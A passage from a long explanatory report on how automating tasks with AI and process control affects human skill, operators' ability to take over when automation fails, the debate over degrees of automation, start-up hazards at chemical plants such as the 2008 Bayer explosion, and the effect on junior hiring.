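| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after AI was removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after AI was removed) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop could be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether.

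The Norwegian result does not rule out a modest loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds were an estimated 31% lower. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors did benefit from AI, but their last period came about 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

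A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with a temporary effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Doctors worked both with and without AI, much as in Poland, but their detection without it did not decline. The study compared 4,712 matched patients and, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors. It was not randomized, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

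Henry and East (2026) raised a different worry about the Japanese data in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors had found more invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI, and Henry and East suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that these cancers were large enough to see without help. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a likelier explanation.

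Some doctors dispute that a lower score without AI is a problem in itself. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors get less practice at what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Doctors need those same abilities to take over from the AI. In their response, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had meant the study only to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists their study as the only direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

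### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

There is stronger evidence that people can fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

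The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin report the difference as 17%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, too small a difference to rule out chance. Scores differed most on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. A person needs this skill to take over faulty code from AI. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug.

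Scores varied widely with what people handed over. The four participants who left all the coding to AI took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz that followed. The seven who asked it only about concepts, and wrote the code and fixed the errors themselves, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The second group kept the work that taught them most and took only two and a half minutes longer. But the groups were tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the better programmers may simply have asked for less help. The experiment also covers less than an hour of learning, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, acknowledges that a quiz taken straight afterwards may not predict long-term skill.

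Two later experiments tested whether people understand code they have just produced with AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. One group had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group produced better games in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

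All the students then had to extend their game without the agent. The agent group started with better code but did not do much better, and did worse once the researchers adjusted for that head start. Among students who had used the agent, weaker programmers produced first versions as good as those of stronger ones but understood their code less well. An employer who looked only at the finished work could not tell which of them would be able to take over.

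Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, planted errors in code that 35 students, academics and developers had produced minutes earlier, some of it by hand and some with AI. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in code they had written by hand than in code they had produced with AI, and finished the search 20% faster. The gap is modest, and each task involved one short piece of code. People who relied heavily on AI and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI.

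The effect also appears outside programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Giving up early would be a serious weakness when taking over from a machine, because the person often starts with a problem the machine could not solve.

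Other studies have found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with an AI code generator did as well without it as those who had trained by hand, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without AI, and reported that those trained with it did better work later. That result runs against the generation effect, but the study covered only six doctors and used existing records.

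A larger data set suggests that the effect depends on who is learning and how. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this did not hold for those who had qualified for elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better performance without AI. This may be because the contests select people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. The data are observational, so they cannot show that AI caused either pattern.

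None of these studies follows a workplace until the people who learned the job by hand have left. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the generation effect is hard to observe. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which firms are adopting AI.

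## Does it matter whether analysis or decisions are handed over first?

An organization can also automate a single task in stages and must decide how far to go. A plant's computer can identify a fault, recommend a response or carry one out. The operator keeps a different job in each case and gets different practice from it.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The table applies these stages to an invented example in which a chemical reactor is losing its cooling water and a temperature alarm sounds.

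| Stage | What has to happen | What the operator still does if automation stops after this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Pick out the temperature, the cooling flow and the pump speed from hundreds of readings | Finds the cause, chooses a response and carries it out |
| Analysing it | Connect the high temperature with a low cooling flow and a normal pump speed, which suggests a blocked filter | Chooses a response and carries it out |
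| Choosing an action | Decide to switch to the spare cooling line and keep the reactor running | Carries out the response |
| Carrying it out | Open the valves on the spare line and close the others | Watches, and takes over if the automation fails |

The machine can also do more or less of the work within a stage. When choosing an action, for example, it might list several responses, recommend one, or go ahead with one unless the operator objects in time. A firm also doesn't have to automate the stages in order, since an automatic trip can shut equipment down without diagnosing anything.

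The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, across the stages from gathering information to carrying out the action. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or also takes on later stages. A system that diagnoses a fault and recommends a response has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses the fault. There is no agreed way to compare a system that does all the analysis with one that does a little of both the analysis and the decision-making.

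### What happens when the help stops

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three degrees of automation in a simulated control task. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's life-support system and deal with faults such as blocked or leaking valves. A quarter of the students worked without an aid, and the rest had one of three. The first aid only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third also carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. All the students started by working manually. Those with an aid then used it for three 40-minute periods before returning to manual work.

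The aids helped while they worked properly. Students who had one got almost every diagnosis right, compared with 91% for those without. Students with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to send the correct repair order, while those with either of the other aids took 28 seconds.

After the aids were removed, the students whose aid had only diagnosed or recommended kept the oxygen level within limits better than they had at the start, probably because of practice. The students whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, because the difference appeared on one of three measures, and only when they combined the other two groups. All the groups could still diagnose faults as well as before.

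The students with the most automated aid still had a checkpoint, because nothing happened until they confirmed the plan. But approving a plan gave them no practice in carrying it out. They also spent less time checking the diagnosis than students whose aid only diagnosed, and for the most complex faults they tended to skip the checks that required them to operate the system.

Choosing and carrying out the actions themselves did not protect students from a wrong analysis. Near the end of the last period with the aids, each aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 students with the diagnosis-only aid accepted it, as did seven of the 14 who also got a list of actions and five of the 14 whose aid carried out the actions. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Among the 14 students without an aid, only one misdiagnosed the same fault.

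The experimenters had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the error. A firm that records whether staff opened the right screens would count these 11 as having checked the aid.

### What 18 experiments found together

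Human factors researchers call the suspected trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation is expected to improve results and reduce workload when the automation works, but to make results worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a meta-analysis that Onnasch led in 2014 to test this, which combined 18 experiments, including the one with the space capsule.

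The experiments had too little in common for the researchers to average their results directly, so they used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated. They then ranked them by outcome, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It runs from +1, when the outcome rises with every step in automation, to −1, when it falls with every step.

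To calculate it, one takes every pair of conditions and counts the pairs in which the outcome rises with automation and the pairs in which it falls:

tau = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in outcome)

The three aids for the space capsule make three pairs. When students returned to manual work, those who had used the diagnosis aid and those who had used the recommendation aid count as tied. In the other two pairs, the students who had used the more automated aid did worse. So tau is (0 − 2)/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82. The meta-analysis averaged tau across experiments.

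| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Average rank correlation | Results of individual experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.509 | Better in 12 of 16 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | −0.337 | Worse in 5 of 9 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.242 | Lower in 6 of 12, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | −0.294 | Lower in 5 of 11, higher in 2 |

The averages are all in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but a rank correlation measures only how consistently an outcome rises or falls, not by how much. Tau for the space capsule would be the same whether the oxygen was outside its limits for an extra ten seconds or an extra ten minutes. So +0.509 and −0.337 don't show that the routine benefit outweighs the harm in a takeover. Whether it does depends on how large each effect is, how often the automation fails and how much damage a poor takeover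 does.

The evidence for the harm is also weaker than the evidence for the benefit. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. By that test, chance alone would produce an average at least as negative as theirs about 3% of the time for manual performance and 5% for situation awareness. Testing in both directions would double those figures, leaving only the routine benefit below the usual 5% threshold. But the method may understate the harm, because small experiments often miss real differences and it counts each missed difference as a tie.

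### Is there a line between analysis and choice?

The most important evidence on the order of automation comes from six of the 18 experiments, which compared aids that support analysis with aids that also choose or carry out an action. The average correlation in these six was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a return to manual work. The researchers concluded that the risk rises sharply when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. They attributed this to people staying aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, which helps them if the automation breaks down.

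The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlations for the individual experiments show that only two of the six measured performance after a return to manual work. One was the space capsule experiment, and the other came from the same research group in Berlin. Their correlations average about −0.91. In the space capsule experiment, students who received a list of recommended actions took over as well as those who received only a diagnosis. Performance fell only when the aid also carried out the actions, which is one stage later than the proposed line.

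Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also found that the last stage, carrying out the actions, mattered most. They had 30 people do a simulated control task, dividing the work between person and computer in various ways, and made the automation fail several times. In normal conditions, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Letting the computer choose among the options improved performance only slightly, but it lowered workload and raised situation awareness. The rise in awareness is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose awareness once they stop choosing.

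The best support for handing over analysis but leaving the choice of action to people comes from cases where the machine is still running but gives wrong information or advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with pilots who had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid showed the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the aid that recommended an action hurt their performance more. Many pilots followed its recommendation even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that it was wrong.

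Other results don't fit a simple rule. In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, which used an earlier version of the space capsule task, people took over better after working with an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than after working with one that only recommended actions. The group with the veto seems to have checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully. But the two groups were under different time pressure and strong practice effects blurred the comparison, so Manzey and colleagues consider the result hard to interpret.

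Keeping control of the final action may also help people stay attentive while the automation is working. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets for a pilot. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept control of releasing the weapon than under full automation. This result concerns attention during normal operation and doesn't show how well the pilots would have taken over from the automation.

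The uncertainty about where the line falls matters in practice. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes support systems that Idaho National Laboratory has been developing for nuclear control rooms. These systems assess the plant and recommend actions, but leave the operators to carry them out. They are already past the line if the risk rises when a machine starts choosing, but if it rises only when the machine starts acting, the operators have kept the part that matters most for takeover.

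### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) presents the sharpest challenge to the lumberjack effect. It tested the effect with eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews worked through operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer help. While they were testing the pressure-relief system, one valve stuck open, and they had to close another valve to block it. The same fault caused trouble again in later disturbances, including an automatic shutdown of the reactor.

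Crews handled the failure about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not change measurably. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the valve had failed but the computer that guided the crews through the procedures had not. A working aid could easily help a crew manage a broken valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters should have withdrawn the aid without warning or made it give wrong advice. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation that improves routine performance also worsens performance when the automation fails.

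They also objected to the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They added that eight crews may be too few to detect a real difference. The crews themselves reported more trouble cooperating with the automation and staying involved as its degree rose, which fits the lumberjack effect.

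Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). With data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, they had a much better chance of detecting an effect, but they again found none on response time or crews' task performance. They also pointed out that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness, such as error counts.

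*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues from aviation incidents that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. Automation can run exactly as designed and still leave people in trouble, for instance when a faulty sensor gives it wrong data. In the nuclear scenario, the stuck valve meant that the conditions for the next step were not met, so the automated procedure could not continue. The crews had to step in even though the computer was not broken.

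In this part of the dispute, the two sides are largely discussing different events. The nuclear experiment is good evidence that skilled crews can handle a plant fault while a highly automated aid is still working. It is much weaker evidence about crews whose aid stops working or misdiagnoses the plant. A firm needs to prepare for all three events, and the experiment should not reassure it about the last two.

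Researchers still disagree about whether situation awareness is a valid concept and how to measure it. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the concept against a critique by de Winter and Eisma, who also cited evidence that measures of awareness correlate poorly with performance. Until researchers agree on a measure, how well people take over is better evidence than their awareness scores.

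### The wider case against levels

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. They accept that the results may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but see little support for applying them to complex workplaces.

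Only one of those four experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a return to manual work, and it found no significant effect. So the meta-analysis contains almost no evidence about whether professionals perform worse when they take over from more automated systems.

A second objection is that nobody can reliably say how automated a real job is. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed a 1998 nuclear simulator experiment in which specialists had sorted six scenarios into high and low automation. They tried to reproduce the sorting by counting the interlocks, controllers and other automatic devices in use and measuring how long each was active. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. A manager will struggle to rank the options for a whole plant if researchers can't rank six scenarios in one simulator.

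In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power. Experts found 17 probable cases in which operators had lost touch with the process, but closer study did not show the drop in performance that the researchers had expected. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no clear effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. Most of the participants in the 2002 experiment were engineers working alone, not licensed crews.

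People who design and use automation have had mixed experiences with levels of automation. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in simple levels, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the concept of levels useful, and nobody said yes. The car industry, by contrast, has adopted a standard set of levels of driving automation.

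These criticisms count against using the degree of automation as a formula to predict how people will perform. They are less of a problem for using the four stages as a checklist, because a manager can ask who gathers the information, who analyses it, who chooses and who acts without combining the answers into one number. The icing experiment also used professional pilots in a realistic simulator, and it did matter there whether the machine recommended an action.

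### Handing over analysis first

None of the experiments on either side of this dispute used today's AI. The student programming experiment by Balepur and colleagues comes closer, because only one group's AI edited the files itself. But that AI also did more of the analysis and made more of the choices, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these left the students understanding their code less well.

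In the colonoscopy studies, the AI mostly analyses and the doctor decides what to do. If AI did cause the fall in detection at the Polish centres, people can get worse at a task even when the AI never chooses or acts. The decline was in finding growths, the part of the work the AI had taken on.

A firm that hands over analysis before action therefore keeps its operators in practice for only part of what they must do when they take over from the AI. Operators who still choose and carry out responses will know how to work the valves and how the process reacts, but they may no longer be able to tell which valve needs attention when the AI gives no answer or a wrong one. Bainbridge's warning that unused knowledge fades applies to diagnosis as much as to manual skill.

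The firm could keep operators diagnosing faults by having them commit to their own explanation of some alarms before they see the AI's. This takes time on every alarm it covers, and it is least practical when the plant needs a response within seconds. It would also show how often people and AI disagree. Asking for the human answer first might catch errors that a later check would miss. In the space capsule experiment, most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at the right readings after seeing the aid's answer, though the experiment did not test having them answer first.

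Analysis-first automation may not last long if the firm mainly wants to save money. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, automating the execution of actions brought the largest gain in normal conditions but also hurt recovery. A firm that already uses AI for diagnosis will therefore find its next big saving in execution, the stage that people may most need to keep. An advice-only phase, like the one at ENEOS Materials before its AI took control, lets the firm measure takeovers before it automates execution.

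Operators can also hand a decision to the AI long before the firm chooses to automate it. If they approve every recommendation without forming their own view, the AI is making the decision in practice, even though the written procedure still assigns it to a person. A low rejection rate does not prove that this has happened, because the recommendations may be good. The firm could find out by occasionally withholding a recommendation in a simulator and seeing what the operators decide.

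## What is left to people when the easiest tasks go first?

Operators of chemical plants and refineries have worked for decades with the results of automating the easiest tasks first. Engineers automated steady running early because it suits a feedback loop: the set point rarely moves, most disturbances are small, and the controller can correct a poor adjustment with the next one. Start-up is harder to automate because there is no steady state to return to. Operators have to bring levels, temperatures, pressures and flows up in the right order, and a controller tuned for a full, hot vessel may behave badly with an empty, cold one.

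The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, a federal agency that investigates serious accidents at chemical plants, published *After Katrina* (2005), a bulletin for plants restarting after the hurricane. It warned that staff run many automatic systems manually during start-up. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, made the same point in its *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) and added that plants built to run continuously may start up so rarely that staff have little experience of the steps.

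Shutdown relies more on a mix of automation and human work. Automatic trips can stop equipment in an emergency, but people still carry out much of a planned shutdown, deal with most upsets and restart the plant afterwards.

Start-up can be automated. *Eliminating Difficult Start Ups with State Based Controls* (2012), a conference paper, describes fully automated start-ups in which the operator only approves each stage. But a firm has less reason to pay for this when a unit starts up once every few years, so start-up is often left to people.

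### How dangerous is the leftover work?

The CSB's *Safety Digest* on start-ups and shutdowns reports that process safety incidents, such as fires, explosions and toxic releases, happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. It also reports that half of those in refining happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

The CSB took the first figure from a 1995 CCPS guideline, which cites an insurance broker's 1992 review of large property losses. The CSB released its digest in July 2018, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018), so the data were at least 26 years old by then. The figure is probably a rate per hour of operation, but the CSB does not explain the calculation.

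The second figure comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article in the magazine Chemical Processing that the CSB calls a 2010 study of refining. In it, two ExxonMobil engineers explain a method for reviewing hazards. They took the figure from 1998 articles by a consultant, I. M. Duguid, who also counted incidents at chemical and petrochemical plants. Duguid's *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (2008) put the share at 45%, in a category that includes maintenance.

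The hourly risk of unusual operation depends on both its share of incidents and its share of operating time. The ExxonMobil engineers estimate that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time outside normal operation. If unusual operation takes up a tenth of the time and accounts for half of all incidents, an hour of it carries nine times the risk of an hour of normal operation, since (0.5/0.1) / (0.5/0.9) = 9.

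Jarvis and Goddard, who work in insurance, provide newer data in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (2017), a review of 100 fires and explosions at oil, gas and petrochemical sites. Start-up alone accounts for a much smaller share of these incidents, and of the CSB's own early investigations.

| Source | What it covers | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duguid | 1,000 incidents in the oil and chemical industries | 1940–2005 | 45% outside normal operation, including maintenance |
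| Jarvis and Goddard | 100 losses of more than $50 million each | 1996–2015 | 19% during start-up |
| CSB | 38 serious incidents that it investigated | 1998–2005 | 8% during start-up of continuous equipment |

The shares differ largely because the reviews used different categories. The last row represents only three accidents, but they killed 22 people, most of them at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. The evidence suggests that start-up is unusually dangerous for the time it takes, but it can't show exactly how much more dangerous, because none of these reviews recorded how many start-ups went well or how long start-ups lasted.

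### A start-up that ended in an explosion

On 28 August 2008 a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia. The explosion is one of three accidents in the digest, and the CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes the full investigation.

The vessel, called the residue treater, destroyed the pesticide methomyl left over in waste solvent. Methomyl releases heat and gas as it breaks down. In normal operation the treater was about half full of solvent at 135°C, so incoming methomyl broke down quickly and did not build up. With the controls on automatic, operators had little to do beyond taking a daily sample.

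Starting the treater took much more work. Operators had to partly fill it with clean solvent, circulate and heat the solvent, and have the laboratory test it before letting any waste in. Interlocks held the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot and circulating, unless someone bypassed them.

The unit ran for only a few months at a time. This was its first restart after a long stoppage, during which Bayer had replaced the vessel and the control system. Operators already used the new system on a neighbouring unit, so managers decided they did not need full formal training on this one. Some readings now appeared in different units of measurement, and operators stuck paper conversion charts to the console. One told investigators that at first "we were pretty much guessing" about the amounts to feed.

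Faulty equipment and poorly adjusted controls upset the solvent mixture, and the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of crystallizing. When staff opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the unit had not made any methomyl yet. Laboratory results showed that it had, but the staff starting up the unit did not review them. The waste going to the treater contained up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice the normal level.

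At about 4 a.m. an operator opened the feed valve by hand and began filling the treater, which was nearly empty and unheated. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the treater was filling, so nobody took the sample that was due.

A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 that evening. The operator suspected a blocked vent pipe, switched the vessel to full cooling and sent two colleagues to look. The vessel exploded eight minutes after the alarm. One of the two colleagues died at the scene and the other died 41 days later. Officials told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

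The treater was starting up and had not run long enough for deposits to block its vent. The operator's experience of normal running still suggested a blocked vent, which would have been a sensible guess on an ordinary day because deposits often clogged that pipe.

Lack of practice was only part of the problem. Some operators were used to bypassing the temperature interlock to cope with an inadequate heater, and the CSB's chairman told Congress that Bayer's managers and engineers had long known about the bypassing. Bayer also restarted the unit without properly checking the new equipment. Many staff had been working 60 to 70 hours a week, although the CSB could not establish whether tiredness contributed.

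### Is start-up dangerous in itself, or do people lack practice?

Start-up may be hazardous however well operators know it, or they may do it badly because they do it so rarely. The treater at Institute is an example of the first explanation, since it was safe only when hot and every start-up began cold. CCPS lists both causes in its bulletin, along with time pressure and long hours.

Operators probably get less practice than they used to. Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, points out that with better control and automatic shutdown systems, operators may work for years without going through a start-up or an emergency. But fewer start-ups also mean fewer chances for an accident. A plant that halves its start-ups will have fewer start-up accidents unless each start-up becomes at least twice as likely to cause one.

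The rarity of start-ups alone can't explain the 19 start-up losses in Jarvis and Goddard's figures. Eight were mechanical failures, in which changing conditions exposed weaknesses that steady running had hidden. More practice at the controls would probably not have prevented most of these. And none of the 100 losses happened during a planned shutdown, although operators presumably get little practice at that either.

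That doesn't rule out lack of practice as a cause. A plant usually gets cooler and emptier during a planned shutdown, so a mistake may do less harm. Unpractised operators may be most dangerous when small mistakes can also do serious harm, as they could at Institute.

In Duguid's records, which go back further, the share of incidents outside normal operation fell from 50% in the 1970s to 47% in the 1980s and 42% in the 1990s. If lack of practice had been making start-ups steadily worse, the share would probably have risen, but better equipment and procedures could have hidden such an effect.

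To separate the two explanations, researchers would need records of both successful and failed start-ups, and of how long it had been since each crew's previous start-up. If accidents per start-up rose with the time since the last one, lack of practice would be a likely cause. Even then, some units may start up often because they keep breaking down, which would make well-practised crews look worse than they are.

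A simulator experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could randomly assign crews to either recent practice at a start-up or none, then have every crew perform the same start-up. The difference between the groups would show how much practice helps. Any accidents among the well-practised crews would show how much danger remains, and so how much a firm might gain by redesigning or automating the start-up instead of training people for it.

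### The case for starting with easy tasks

One advantage of automating the easiest tasks first is that mistakes in routine work often do little damage. A poor valve adjustment while a plant is running steadily may waste some steam or spoil some product, but the next adjustment can correct it.

Frequent tasks also let a firm show that the automation is reliable. Suppose a firm wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the uses are independent, it needs about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. A system that adjusts a valve every 15 minutes, as operators did at the ENEOS Materials column, can reach 3,000 uses in about a month. For a plant start-up that happens once a year, it would take 3,000 years. Simulated start-ups can provide some of the missing evidence, but only if the simulator is accurate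 when the plant is far from its normal state. A good record in steady running is no evidence that the same system can handle a start-up.

People also gain time for difficult cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that tested one way of doing this with about 106,000 women. Half the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. For the other half, AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

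Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

This is strong evidence for sorting cases by difficulty, but a radiologist still read every scan. On most scans the AI replaced the second reader, so radiologists kept seeing ordinary scans and making their own judgments. Letting AI clear the low-risk scans alone would be a different test. It would save more work, but radiologists would see few normal scans, and nobody would be in a position to notice a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk.

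The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the sorting and how much from the marks on the scans. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and the trial did not test how well they would read scans without AI after years of working this way.

### Where do beginners learn?

Standardized, clearly structured tasks are easier to hand to AI, and employers often give the same tasks to beginners. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms how they would deal with a hypothetical, lasting need for more capacity in entry-level work. For some managers, chosen at random, the work consisted of standardized tasks such as simple research and data maintenance. For the rest, it consisted of tasks that required judgment, such as interpreting information or preparing individual recommendations.

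On a scale from 1 to 5, managers rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring a beginner at about 3.2 for standardized tasks. The rating for complex tasks was 0.54 points lower, after adjustment for differences between firms and managers. They rated the importance of having a person review the AI's results at 4.3 for standardized tasks and about 0.15 points higher for complex ones.

Managers therefore favoured something close to easiest-first automation, with human oversight of nearly everything. But they were answering about an imagined case, and a manager can rate review as very important without giving anyone time to do it.

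A firm also needs people who can review the work. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced workers if AI does the tasks on which juniors used to learn. About 31% of managers in the survey expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years, and 25% expected it to reduce their hiring of experienced staff. Only 10% expected it to increase their hiring of experienced staff. Most expected no change for either group.

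Researchers disagree about whether AI is already reducing the number of junior jobs. Of the studies Rost and Stephany review, one found a substantial fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens after accounting for remote work. A third found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, and that the remaining junior jobs asked for more experience. Beginners can't easily get that experience if every employer expects other employers to provide it.

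People can still learn after they hand off the simple work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats whether AI erodes skill as an open question. It cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving and their skill with mathematical operations. But schools set out to teach, whereas a firm that gives its routine work to AI has to pay separately for training that used to come with the job. AI can also do the reasoning and writing that students with calculators still had to do themselves.

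Tasks that are easy for a machine can be hard for a person. Holding a process steady by hand took skill and experience, yet a simple controller could take it over early. In *Expertise*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on a job depends on whether it removes the least expert or the most expert tasks. For example, computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks kept the tasks that needed more expertise, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. The opposite happened to the inventory clerks, who kept the tasks that needed less expertise.

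Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across US occupations over four decades. They studied pay and employment, not safety, but automation could make oversight harder whether it removes the least expert tasks or the most expert ones. If it removes the least expert tasks, the remaining workers are better able to catch its mistakes, but there are fewer of them and newcomers have no simple work to start on. If it removes the most expert tasks, the firm can fill the jobs more easily, but the people it hires may never learn enough to see when the machine is wrong.

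## What happens when saving labour sets the order?

If a machine does one hour of each operator's work per shift, the company still pays every operator for the whole shift. It saves on wages only when it employs fewer people. Cost-first automation therefore tends to come with job cuts, and the plant loses people who did routine work but could also have noticed an odd reading or run part of the plant during an emergency.

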